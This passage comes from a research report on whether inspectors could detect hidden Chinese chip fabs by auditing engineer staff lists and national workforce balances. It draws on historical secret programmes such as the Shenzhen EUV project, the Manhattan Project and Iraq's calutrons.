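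In the example above, only 56 per cent of real staff are on site on a weekday afternoon. A sample of 60 should contain three false names and 57 real employees, about 25 of whom will be absent for ordinary reasons. Inspectors would therefore have to work out which three of the roughly 28 absentees do not work there.

They could return for the night shift, wait for people to come back from holiday, and ask colleagues what the others do. Each delay gives the state time to fetch someone from the hidden fab. If it can produce a convincing person or excuse for half of its false names, the chance that 60 checks expose at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent:

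1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.78

Inspectors would need 119 names to restore the original 95 per cent, or 239 if the state can explain away three-quarters of the false names.

Inspectors may also fail to confirm some real employees, perhaps because those employees are seriously ill or have just resigned. If this happens with 1 per cent of them, an honest fab would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one unresolved name in a sample of 60, so a single one cannot justify an accusation. Inspectors could instead check 150 names and raise an alarm only if five or more remain unresolved. An honest fab would fail this test about 2 per cent of the time, and one with 5 per cent false names would fail about 95 per cent of the time, provided that inspectors reject every false excuse for a missing employee.

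Remote work is the most convenient excuse for an engineer's absence from a declared fab because it has no end date. A yield engineer can study defect maps from home, and a video call would not show which city the engineer was in. An equipment engineer, however, has to be at the fab to replace a pump. An agreement could therefore limit remote staff by occupation, and inspectors could count anyone above the limit as unaccounted for.

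Inspectors would do better to measure hours on site over several weeks. An engineer at a hidden fab can travel back for an inspection, but cannot spend 160 hours a month at both places. If the gates logged entries and exits reliably, inspectors could list everyone who spent less than, say, 80 hours on site in a month and check only those people. Many of them would be on long leave. A state could still rotate its engineers, sending each to the hidden fab in alternate months, so the records would have to cover at least half a year.

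To find workers who are missing from the list, inspectors reverse the test, stopping people at random inside the fab and looking for them on the staff, agency and visitor lists. At the fab that reported 3,000 of its 3,750 workers, one person in five would be unlisted, so stopping 14 people would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unlisted worker.

### Earlier inspectors at the gate

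Arms inspectors have monitored factory gates before, usually to check what left the site. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry one of these missiles, but they did not need to know how many people worked inside.

The closest precedent for counting staff is a 1975 agreement between Egypt and Israel. It allowed each country to operate an electronic surveillance station in the Sinai buffer zone between their armies, with no more than 250 technical and administrative staff. American civilians monitored all movement into and out of both stations. But the stations were small and isolated, and the danger was that they would have too many people, so neither side had anything to gain by padding its staff list.

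The same agreement limited each army to 8,000 men in the zones nearest the buffer. A later force of soldiers and civilians from twelve nations took over checking troop and equipment limits under the 1979 peace treaty. According to the Washington Institute, it operates checkpoints and observation posts in Sinai and along the border. Soldiers, like engineers, can move overnight, but they are easier to see, and inspectors do not have to judge how experienced they are.

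Stationing inspectors permanently at a fab would have a civilian precedent. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, who observe daily operations and check compliance with safety rules. Scher proposes stationing full-time auditors inside organisations that might do banned AI research. An inspector who spent a year at a fab would get to know the engineers in each department and might notice if nobody ever mentioned someone on the list.

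None of these arrangements checked a factory's staff list against the people who worked there. The individual steps are common in ordinary auditing, but nobody has tried them against a government that wanted the audit to fail.

### Comparing people with output

Inspectors can also compare a fab's staff with its production, using the fab's own past figures because staffing ratios vary too much between fabs. CXMT's prospectus shows how far even one company's figures can shift. Its account of production doesn't give the number of wafers but reports what the fabs consumed. The table sets 2023 at 100 and doubles the figures for the first half of 2025 to give a yearly rate. For silicon wafers, it divides spending by the company's price index.

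| | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average staff | 100 | 131 | 163 |
| Electricity | 100 | 163 | 211 |
| Water | 100 | 158 | 201 |
| Wafers bought for production | 100 | 159 | 140 |

In 2024 CXMT's electricity use grew twice as fast as its workforce. If the workforce had grown as fast as electricity use, the company would have employed an average of about 14,550 people, but it employed about 11,730. It could have added 2,800 false names to its employment records that year, and its staff per unit of electricity would have looked the same as in 2023. The actual ratio fell, which is easy to explain because existing fabs were running closer to capacity and new machines were using power, but an inspector could not have predicted the fall to within a few hundred people.

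Physical inputs are better at exposing hidden production. CXMT's electricity and water use grew at nearly the same rate, with power per tonne of water rising by only 3 per cent in 2024 and 2 per cent in early 2025. A fab that made a quarter more wafers than it reported would have to falsify its electricity and water readings, as well as its orders for chemicals and silicon. Purchases are less reliable over short periods. CXMT seems to have bought fewer wafers in 2025 while using more power, perhaps because it had stocked up the year before.

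None of these checks would detect a diversion as small as the 830 wafers a month in the earlier middle case. At a fab that declares 40,000 wafers a month, it would add 2 per cent to output and need only about 20 more engineers, so inspectors would have to find it by counting wafers.

### When the state controls the records

The state that signs the agreement also runs the tax offices, the insurance funds and the regulator, so it could invent an employee and order these offices to create matching records. However, an invented employee can't appear in person. China's *Social Insurance Law* (2018) gives individuals the right to look up their own contributions, so inspectors could ask each engineer in the sample to log in and show their work history. This would be difficult to stage for an invented employee, but a real engineer secretly on loan to an undeclared fab could do it easily.

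Saved copies of old filings are harder to falsify than current records. Companies have published their insured headcounts every year since the 2016 reports, and anybody can save the filings. A state that wanted to explain 1,000 extra engineers at a declared fab could not add them to filings that foreign governments already held. It would have to start inflating the headcounts years before the agreement or hide the increase in a period of rapid hiring. CXMT's workforce grew by 4,253 in 2024, which would have been more than enough to hide 1,000 engineers.

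A state is also limited by how many people would know that a staff list was false. A department head, for example, would notice if a tenth of the team never came to work. Scher suggests that organisations submit regular declarations of compliance signed by at least five employees from different divisions. The heads of a fab's lithography, etching and yield groups could sign their own staff lists in the same way. A state could still get false lists signed by choosing loyal managers, but it would need them in every department from which it borrowed engineers.

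### Privacy and trade secrets

Engineers and their employers would have good reasons to object to disclosing these records. A list of people who can run a 7-nanometre process would help foreign companies recruit them, foreign governments impose sanctions on them and intelligence services approach them. Months of gate records would show when each person arrived, left, fell ill or went on leave. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power.

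A company would worry about what its staffing reveals. If a fab has twice as many engineers on one production step as its competitors do, that step is probably causing trouble. But companies already publish a good deal about their staff. CXMT's prospectus breaks down the company's workforce by age, education and type of work, even though it identifies some major customers only by letter. Inspectors could accept broad occupations, such as process engineer or equipment engineer, without asking who works on which step.

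Coded identifiers would hide most employees' names from inspectors. A computer would replace each identity number on the payroll, the insurance list and the gate log with a code that was always the same for the same person. Inspectors could then check whether a code was on all three lists, or whether two fabs had claimed the same engineer, without knowing who it was. The company would reveal names only for the 60 or 150 people in the sample.

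The obvious way to make such codes, hashing each worker's identity number, is not safe. A hash function turns a number into a scrambled string that nobody can unscramble directly, but a Chinese identity number consists of a place code, a date of birth, a three-digit serial number and a check digit. With about 3,000 places, 45 years of birth dates and 1,000 serial numbers, working adults have only about 50 billion possible identity numbers. A single graphics card could hash them all in under a minute and match every code to its owner.

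A secret key mixed into each calculation would prevent this, but either side could misuse the whole key. Inspectors could use it to identify every engineer, and the state could use it to issue two codes for one engineer, who would then look like two people. Each side could instead supply half of the key to a computer that both have examined. The computer could stay at the fab with the gate records, and inspectors could query it there, so that no file on the engineers' movements left the country.

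## What secret programmes show about missing specialists

Nobody has yet tried to find a hidden fab by counting engineers. The nearest evidence comes from other secret programmes that drew specialists away from ordinary work. These cases show whether anyone noticed a programme, or worked out its size, because specialists had gone missing, moved or become too numerous for their country's declared work.

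### The Shenzhen lithography project

The most relevant recent case is the Chinese project to copy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The team failed to make it as compact as ASML's machine, which is about the size of a school bus, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. By December 2025 the prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip.

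The team includes former ASML engineers, some of them Chinese-born and recently retired. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the compound, the recruit recognised former ASML colleagues, who were also using aliases, and managers told the recruit to call them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building or that they were there.

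About 100 recent graduates take apart EUV machines and older deep-ultraviolet ones. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. Huawei coordinates a much larger group of thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. Its own staff on semiconductor teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week. The teams do not know what the others are doing.

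Almost all of this came from a handful of people who knew about the project and spoke anonymously. The reporters also found Chinese policy papers, dating back to 2019, that offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan. In March 2025, an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. These documents showed that China was hiring lithography experts, which was already public knowledge, but they did not reveal the prototype in Shenzhen. The story appeared most of a year after the team had finished the prototype.

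An engineer balance would probably have missed the project too, because each group of workers falls outside it for a different reason.

| Group | Treatment in an engineer balance |
|---|---|
| Former ASML engineers | Returnees, if they entered China under their real names; otherwise absent |
| About 100 recent graduates | Not counted, because they have less than five years' experience |
| Thousands of engineers at Huawei and state institutes | Already counted with their employers |

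The false identities are a more serious problem for inspectors than the numbers. A random check of names would expose an invented employee, but a real engineer with a false identity card could pass it. Inspectors might still notice a gap in the engineer's work history, such as a lithography expert in their sixties whose insurance record began in 2020, unless the state had also invented an earlier career. The previous employer could give them limited help, since European privacy law restricts how far ASML can keep track of former staff.

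Tracking Lin Nan, the best-known former ASML scientist, would have led inspectors to Shanghai rather than to the secret laboratory in Shenzhen. Lin, once ASML's head of light-source technology, left the Netherlands in 2021 for a research institute in Shanghai. *China Achieves Breakthrough in EUV Light Source Technology* (Zhang, 2025) described Lin's ASML background and the team's latest results eight months before the Reuters story. In October 2025 Lin moved to Beihang University, where a university page lists several papers from 2026 and invites applications from people who want to work on EUV light sources. Asia Times found nothing public that connected Lin to the Shenzhen laboratory. Inspectors could have learned from Lin's career that China was working on EUV light, but not that it had a secret compound.

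A rough figure for the workforce was already circulating. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports from March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine at a factory in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, and says that Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier were coordinating more than 3,000 researchers on several kinds of chipmaking equipment. This fits the "thousands" that Reuters heard about. There is no sign that anyone reached either number by noticing that researchers were missing from their previous workplaces.

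### Developments in 2026

*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary told ASML in June 2026 that one of its EUV machines might be operating in China. Washington has published no evidence for this suspicion. ASML denied it, arguing among other things that the machines need constant servicing and that nobody could run one without ASML knowing. That argument depends on ASML employing nearly everyone who can keep an EUV machine working, so it is less convincing if some of those people have left the company for Shenzhen.

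In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that having a machine teaches engineers about its parts but does not give them the experience needed to make thousands of processes work together. The people who spoke to Reuters also said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. If so, experienced people are a bottleneck. But the group that mattered most was probably small, and it had learned the trade abroad, so inspectors would have learned very little about it from a national survey of Chinese engineers.

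*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still made no chips by August. In September, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Financial Times investigation, which reported that Huawei was also coordinating work on deep-ultraviolet machines. The newspaper, again citing people familiar with the arrangement, said Huawei was paying suppliers and helping to get their machines into fabs, including SMIC's.

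Chinese organisations also publicise this kind of work themselves. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a Shanghai startup that unveiled a prototype EUV light source in October and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Experts doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade, and one suspected that such announcements were meant to persuade Washington to lift its export restrictions.

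The Shenzhen project is an imperfect test because it develops a machine and does not make chips in quantity. It needs experts in optics, lasers and precision mechanics, few of whom would count as fab specialists. It can also stop for a month without ruining any wafers. A hidden fab would have to keep its engineers at work for years, which ought to make their absence from other jobs easier to notice.

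### The Huawei-linked fabs

A network of fabs with alleged links to Huawei is a closer comparison, although the company allegedly hid only its involvement, and the buildings were visible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, made the allegation in a presentation to its members that Bloomberg saw. According to TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023), the association believed that Huawei had acquired at least two plants, was building at least three more and was receiving about $30 billion in state funding. Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023) reports that the purpose was to get around US sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* lists five fabs, which were to make products ranging from memory to image sensors.

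The workers who helped expose part of the network were builders, not chip specialists. Bloomberg's reporters went to the construction sites and saw the names of Taiwanese companies on safety vests, according to an extract from their investigation at OODA Loop. Another Taiwanese company had announced on its website that it would build chemical supply systems for two of the chipmakers, but later removed the reference. Taiwan's government then began investigating four suppliers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan probe suppliers helping Huawei build chip plants under radar*.

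The most detailed map of the network came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) traced who owned each company and studied satellite images. One image showed that a company free to import American machines was building its cleanroom across the street from a blacklisted chipmaker. They estimated that the network spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, up 27 per cent in a year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

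None of this evidence involved fab engineers, and the personnel details that came later were sparse. DIGITIMES reported in July 2025 that Japanese and Taiwanese industry veterans had shaped SwaySure, the network's memory maker. That September, Patel and colleagues described new fabs "staffed by Huawei employees" without saying how many.

Even a network this big would have been hard to detect by counting engineers, although its purchases were large enough for outsiders to estimate. The growth rate implies spending of about $5.7 billion in 2023, or $13 billion over the two years. Assuming that machines for the older processes most of these fabs use cost roughly $100 million for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, $13 billion would equip about 130,000 wafers a month. At 25 engineers per 1,000 wafers, the fabs would need about 3,300 engineers, of whom perhaps 2,000 would have five years'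 experience. That is 3 per cent of China's estimated 69,000 experienced fab engineers, and that estimate could easily be wrong by a third.

### Physicists who went quiet

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, made the best-known inference from missing specialists. In 1940 he and a colleague, Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, searched foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh for responses to the discovery. He found none, and saw that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

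Flerov's conclusion was correct. American physicists had been holding back papers on fission since 1940 under a voluntary scheme. But he could not tell from the silence how large the project was. The silence began when only a few research groups were at work, and it would have looked much the same in 1944, when the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. Stalin also had other sources. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) recounts that Soviet spies had obtained British reports on a uranium bomb by the autumn of 1941.

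The same reasoning would have misled anyone who applied it to the Soviet Union. After the German invasion in June 1941, most Soviet nuclear physicists left their research for more urgent war work, such as protecting ships from magnetic mines. A foreign reader who noticed that they had stopped publishing might have inferred a bomb project when hardly any existed. A lack of publications is also weaker evidence of a secret fab, because process engineers publish little even when their work is open.

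Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who worked on the British bomb, tried something closer to a headcount. A German journal regularly listed the physics lectures at the country's universities, so he could see who was teaching what, and where. In his memoir *Bird of Passage* (1985), he recalls that most German physicists were still in their usual places and teaching their usual subjects, which suggested that Germany had no crash programme.

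This is probably the best precedent for using specialists to set a ceiling, and the ceiling was right. Germany had a uranium project, but it never grew beyond small research groups, and many of their members kept their university posts. The Allies could not have detected a project of that size from the lecture lists, and the lists did not reassure them enough to stop looking. They feared a German bomb until November 1944, when an American mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

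### Counting Soviet scientists

After the Second World War, the United States had good reason to find out how many scientists the Soviet Union had and what they were doing. In October 1946 Soviet forces rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists and took them east, most within a day or so. Western governments knew about the removals almost at once, but they learned much less about the specialists' work until the 1950s, when the Germans began to come home and intelligence officers could question them. The Soviet authorities had kept many of the Germans away from the main Soviet design teams, so even a perfect record of where each one lived would have given a misleading picture of the missile programme.

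American intelligence also underestimated the pace of the Soviet bomb project. In July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United States found out by collecting radioactive dust from the air.

In 1950, when the project's existence was no longer in doubt, the CIA estimated its workforce at 330,000 to 460,000 people, according to Holloway. Most of them were miners, many in Eastern Europe, and only 5,000 to 8,000 worked in research. About 10,000 of the total were technically qualified.

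Those 10,000 are the nearest equivalent to a hidden fab's engineers. The Soviet Union had about 400,000 graduate engineers at the time, so the 10,000 were equal to 2.5 per cent of that total. To detect a gap of that size with 90 per cent probability and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a count would have needed a standard error of about 3,400 people, or 0.85 per cent of the total. The miners were far more numerous and harder to conceal, but a fab has no comparable unskilled workforce.

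General counts of Soviet scientists became much better in the 1950s. In *Soviet Professional Manpower* (1955), the American economist Nicholas DeWitt drew on Soviet publications and reported that Soviet universities produced more than twice as many engineering graduates a year as American ones. The same year Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, warned that the Soviet Union would produce 1.2 million graduates in science and engineering during the decade, compared with 900,000 in the United States. These figures alarmed Congress, although DeWitt had cautioned that many Soviet degrees were narrow and that some were earned by correspondence.

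The totals contained almost no information about secret work. The published statistics did not distinguish an engineer in a closed city left off maps from a graduate of the same institute who designed tractors. American officials used the numbers mainly to argue for more spending on science education at home. China's workforce white papers have much the same weakness, because they show how many people the country could draw on but not where it has sent them.

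### Iraq before and after 1991

Counting specialists should have had a good chance of revealing Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which was large for a country of about 18 million people. Later estimates of its size range from several thousand scientists and engineers to more than 20,000 people when construction and support workers are included. Many of the scientists came from Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission. International inspectors visited the Commission's main site, at Tuwaitha, about twice a year.

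The inspectors found all the declared uranium and reported no problem. Their task was to account for material, and nobody had asked them to compare the site's staff with its declared research. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha and at other sites, Iraq was building calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. Other countries had given up the method decades before, so few analysts were looking for it.

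The calutrons came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the programme, and inspectors filmed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military base. That September a team seized documents from the programme's offices in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The papers included personnel records, and Iraq objected that the names could endanger its scientists. The records helped inspectors understand who had done what, but the inspectors already knew that the programme existed.

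A staff comparison before 1991 might have raised questions about missing specialists, but Iraq could have given plausible explanations. It had spent most of the 1980s at war with Iran and was building missiles, chemical weapons and arms factories, all of which needed engineers. Some of these projects were also secret, so inspectors with a list of missing scientists could not have told which programme employed them.

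Iraq also provides a rare example of the opposite error, in which missing names wrongly suggested a hidden weapons programme. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that Iraq had supplied about 400 names of people from its past chemical, biological and missile programmes. Earlier inspectors knew of more than 3,500. Iraq then added about 80 names, which still left 86 per cent missing. This looked like concealment to anyone who already suspected Iraq. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended those programmes years earlier.

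### Cases that nobody can study

Nobody discovered the Shenzhen laboratory, the Huawei-linked fabs, the Soviet bomb or Iraq's calutrons by counting specialists. These cases are weak evidence against the method, mainly because they did not really test it. Nobody had conducted a systematic count with access to staff lists and sites. Even if all four had been real tests, a method that detects 47 per cent of secret programmes would miss all of them about 8 per cent of the time (0.53⁴).

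The sample is also skewed towards programmes that somebody eventually found. Large programmes, with many suppliers and thousands of staff, are more likely to leak. A fab with about 180 engineers would be closer in size to the German uranium project, which Peierls could not detect from lecture lists. If a state has run a programme that small with loyal staff and domestic machines, historians may never hear of it, and nobody can say whether a headcount would have detected it. Tips and defectors may therefore work less well in general than their frequency in the known cases suggests.

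The record would also omit any government that considered a secret programme but dropped it because it could not spare the engineers without somebody noticing. Such cases would support counting. False alarms would weaken the case for it, but they often go unreported. Analysts who suspect a programme because a few scientists have vanished, and then find that the scientists had only changed jobs, have little reason to publish, though the Iraqi list of 2003 is well known because a war followed.

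A fairer test would use a programme whose staff are now partly known. Researchers could give analysts only the patents, job advertisements, university pages and company filings that were public before December 2025, and ask them where China was building an EUV prototype and with how many people. The test should also include similar records from a field with no known secret project, because otherwise it would reward analysts who see hidden programmes everywhere.

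## How much hidden capacity fits within the error

A national balance for China requires separate estimates of how many experienced engineers the country has and how many its declared fabs need. If both came from the same workforce survey, they would match automatically and leave no engineers unaccounted for. The balance below therefore uses workforce surveys for the first estimate and the declared fabs' wafer capacity for the second.

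The count covers all experienced fab engineers, about 69,000 people at the end of 2026, not just the roughly 28,000 who could run advanced production. Wafer figures don't show how many of a fab's engineers could move to a 7-nanometre process, so that guess has to come at the end of the calculation.

### China's total wafer capacity

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has built a database of 1,433 fabs from commercial lists and its own research. The OECD's *The chip landscape* gives the capacity operating in China in September 2025 for six types of chip.

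| Type of chip | Million 8-inch wafers a month | Million in 12-inch equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power and discrete | 6.28 | 2.79 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | 4.23 | 1.88 |
| Analog | 3.64 | 1.62 |
| Commodity memory | 2.37 | 1.05 |
| Specialty memory | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | 0.39 | 0.17 |

These rows add up to far more than China's total, because a fab that can make two types of chip counts in full under both. The OECD gives the total only in its charts. Kotasthane (2025), in *The Chip Landscape*, reads it as 12 to 13 million 8-inch wafers a month, or 5.3 to 5.8 million in 12-inch equivalent, spread over 181 companies.

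That total includes foreign-owned fabs, since the OECD assigns each fab to the country where it is located. The balance has to include them too, because their engineers live in China and could move to a hidden fab, and Semiconductor Digest reports that foreign companies own a substantial portion of the country's capacity. These fabs may be the easiest to check, because a parent company in Korea or Taiwan has its own copy of the staff list.

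Other figures for China's capacity are much lower. Semiconductor Digest puts China's share of world capacity at 19.1 per cent at the end of 2023, a few points behind Korea and Taiwan, and expects China to take first place in 2026, so about 22 per cent is a fair guess for that year. SEMI (2024) forecast a world total of 33.7 million 8-inch wafers a month for 2025, and SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) expects growth of 5 per cent in 2026. At that share, China would have a capacity of about 7.8 million 8-inch wafers a month, or 3.5 million in 12-inch equivalent.

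Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Semiconductor Digest describes capacity for integrated circuits, whereas the OECD includes power devices and tiny mechanical sensors. China's workforce white papers also cover the integrated-circuit industry, so the OECD's total may include fabs whose engineers the surveys never counted. The balance uses 5 million 12-inch wafers a month, with a range of 3.5 to 6.5 million. The upper end is above Kotasthane's reading because the OECD thinks China's real capacity is probably higher than the OECD's estimate. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to publish their capacity while other countries complain of a glut.

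The OECD gives no margin of error. Its data rest on informed guesses by the companies that sell fab lists, and it considers confidence intervals meaningless for such figures. Estimates for a single company show how large the errors can be. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT closes up 466 percent in Shanghai debut* cites a forecast of roughly 350,000 wafers a month for the memory maker by the end of 2026, while Morningstar estimates 325,000. The difference of 25,000 wafers is 30 times the output of the smallest hidden fab that matters. At the working ratio of 25 engineers per 1,000 wafers, 60 per cent of them experienced, making those wafers would take about 375 experienced engineers, more than three times as many as that fab would need.

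### The balance

Estimating the workforce at declared fabs also requires a ratio of staff to monthly wafer capacity. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) puts SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.059 million 8-inch wafers a month, which implies 42 employees per 1,000 12-inch-equivalent wafers. CXMT had about 22,400 employees in June 2026. If its capacity was then midway between its start-of-year and end-of-year levels, it had about 73 employees per 1,000 wafers, or 79 using Morningstar's lower capacity estimate. Old fabs with small wafers need more people for the same area of silicon, but many of them make simple chips with few layers. A national average of 50 is plausible, with a range of 35 to 75.

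The shares of engineers and of experienced people are those used to estimate the pool, 35 and 60 per cent:

5,000 thousand wafers × 50 × 0.35 × 0.60 = 52,500 experienced engineers

Before the last two steps, the calculation gives 250,000 fab employees, close to the 262,500 that the surveys imply. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the middle values are judgement calls, and other reasonable choices would give from 150,000 to 410,000.

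| Term | Engineers | Likely range | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pool at the end of 2025 | 67,000 | 43,000–103,000 | Survey total, then mostly assumed shares |
| Plus newly experienced in 2026 | 6,000 | 4,000–9,000 | Graduate numbers, then assumed shares |
| Minus retired, emigrated or changed career | 4,000 | 2,500–6,500 | Assumed |
| **Pool at the end of 2026** | **69,000** | **45,000–107,000** | |
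| Minus staff of declared fabs | 52,500 | 28,000–97,000 | Published capacity; ratio from two companies; assumed shares |
| Minus other known work | 10,000 | 5,000–20,000 | Assumed |
| **Unaccounted for** | **6,500** | | |

The opening pool comes from running the five-year university model backwards for one year. Returnees have no separate row because nobody has published a usable number for them. The figure for "Other known work" assumes that inspectors can account for 10,000 of the roughly 14,000 experienced engineers who work outside chipmakers.

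About 4,000 of the 6,500 people left over are engineers working outside chipmakers, whom the inspectors were assumed to miss. The other 2,500 come from the small mismatch between the surveys and the wafer figures, so the remainder is not a sign of a hidden fab. If the declared fabs' real capacity were 10 per cent higher than estimated, they would need another 5,250 engineers, leaving only about 1,250 people unaccounted for.

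To estimate the error, each range can be treated as having a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. With r as half the natural logarithm of the high value divided by the low one, as before:

standard error ≈ middle value × r ÷ 1.645

The standard error of the remainder is about 19,100 people. It would be about 27,000 if all the errors were independent, but the estimates of the pool and the declared staff use the same two shares. If engineers are really 40 per cent of fab staff instead of 35, both estimates rise, and most of the mistake cancels when inspectors subtract one from the other. The 19,100 figure is rough because the ranges are lopsided and partly guessed.

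| Input | Share of the variance | Standard error if this input were exact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff per wafer | 40% | 14,800 |
| Total wafer capacity | 27% | 16,400 |
| Staff in chip manufacturing | 13% | 17,800 |
| Engineers in the pool who work outside chipmakers | 11% | 18,100 |
| Other known work | 5% | 18,700 |
| Shares of engineers and experienced people | 3% | 18,900 |
| One year's flows | 1% | 19,000 |

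Two-thirds of the variance comes from using wafers to estimate declared staff. Inspectors with access to the declared fabs could count everyone there instead. If they also applied the shares of engineers and experienced people they found there to the rest of the industry, the standard error would fall to about 10,500. Most of the remaining error would come from the national surveys and from the engineers who work outside fabs, and counting at declared fabs would not reduce it.

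### What could hide in the remainder

With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the smallest number of hidden people that inspectors could detect is 2.93 standard errors, or about 56,000. That is more than the 52,500 experienced engineers estimated to work in all of China's declared fabs. With a full count at those fabs, the smallest detectable number would still be about 31,000.

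The smallest hidden fab that matters needs about 110 experienced specialists, too few for a national count to detect. If inspectors set the alarm to sound falsely in 5 per cent of balances, such a fab would raise the chance of an alarm only to 5.06 per cent. The count could not detect a fab with ten times the output either, because it needs only about 220 specialists. To detect the smaller fab reliably, inspectors would need a standard error of 38 people, about 500 times smaller than the present one.

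Converting the remainder into chips gives very large numbers. The table assumes 40 per cent of the engineers could run advanced production. The first row uses the working figure of 15 experienced engineers per 1,000 wafers. The second uses 9, because an upper limit on hidden capacity should allow for plants that run with fewer engineers.

| | Specialists | Wafers a month | H100-equivalents a year |
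|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle estimate of the remainder | 2,600 | 170,000 | 21 million |
| 95 per cent ceiling | 15,000 | 1.7 million | 200 million |
| Smaller hidden fab | 110 | 830 | 100,000 |
| Larger hidden fab | 220 | 8,300 | 1 million |

The first row equals all the advanced logic capacity that the OECD lists for China. The ceiling is ten times the world's present stock of AI chips. China could not equip fabs on that scale in secret, so in practice machines, electricity and memory would limit its hidden capacity long before staffing did.

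Counting the chips themselves leaves a much smaller error. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company. That is still a lot of chips, but far fewer than China could make in a single year within the error of the engineer balance.

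### Counting only scarce specialities

Inspectors might do better to count a smaller group that every fab needs, such as process integration and yield engineers. These make up 70 of the 178 engineers in the minimum crew estimated earlier, or 39 per cent, because their work hardly shrinks with the size of the fab. In a large fab the share might be 15 per cent. A small hidden fab would therefore take a larger share of the state's process integration and yield engineers than of its engineers overall.

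The same crew has four lithography process engineers and perhaps four lithography equipment engineers. The next table assumes that 60 per cent of each group must be experienced and that 5 per cent of engineers nationally work in lithography. The narrowest group is lithography engineers who have worked on SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Its size is estimated from a ratio of 25 engineers of all kinds per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity and a forecast capacity of 60,000 wafers a month.

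| Group | People in China | Needed by the hidden fab | Standard error needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All experienced fab engineers | 69,000 | 110 | 38 (0.05%) |
| Integration and yield engineers | 10,000 | 42 | 14 (0.14%) |
| Lithography engineers | 3,500 | 5 | 1.7 (0.05%) |
| Lithography engineers from the 7-nanometre lines | 75 | 5 | 1.7 (2.3%) |

Counting integration and yield engineers makes the task nearly three times easier, but a survey still couldn't do it. Counting lithography engineers doesn't help, because the hidden fab needs so few of them. Only the last group is small enough to be useful, and inspectors would list 75 people by name instead of estimating their number.

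A state could evade such a list by hiring engineers just outside it. According to the OECD, every process at 40 nanometres or finer uses immersion lithography, in which a film of water sharpens the image. Engineers at China's many 28- and 40-nanometre fabs therefore already know the type of machine a hidden fab would use. They would have to learn to align several exposures of the same layer far more precisely, and would presumably waste many wafers while learning. Yield engineers from the same fabs know how to trace defects, but would have to learn to recognise the ones peculiar to the finer process.

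### Following named people

Suppose inspectors list 1,000 senior engineers who have worked on the most advanced production lines, and confirm once a year where each one works. If 5 per cent can't be traced for ordinary reasons, such as illness, a career break or a job abroad, inspectors should expect about 50 unresolved names. Chance would typically move this number by about seven in either direction, so if inspectors raised an alarm at around 61, they would raise a false one in about 5 per cent of the years when there was no hidden plant.

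A hidden fab that took 30 of the 1,000 to lead its teams would raise the expected number of unresolved names to about 79 and trigger the alarm more than 99 per cent of the time. This is far better than the national balance, but it requires inspectors to know the ordinary rate of unresolved names. If they are unsure of that rate by one percentage point, the alarm line must rise to about 70, and the chance of detection falls to 76 per cent. If the state can also provide a convincing job for half of its 30 people, the chance falls to 29 per cent.

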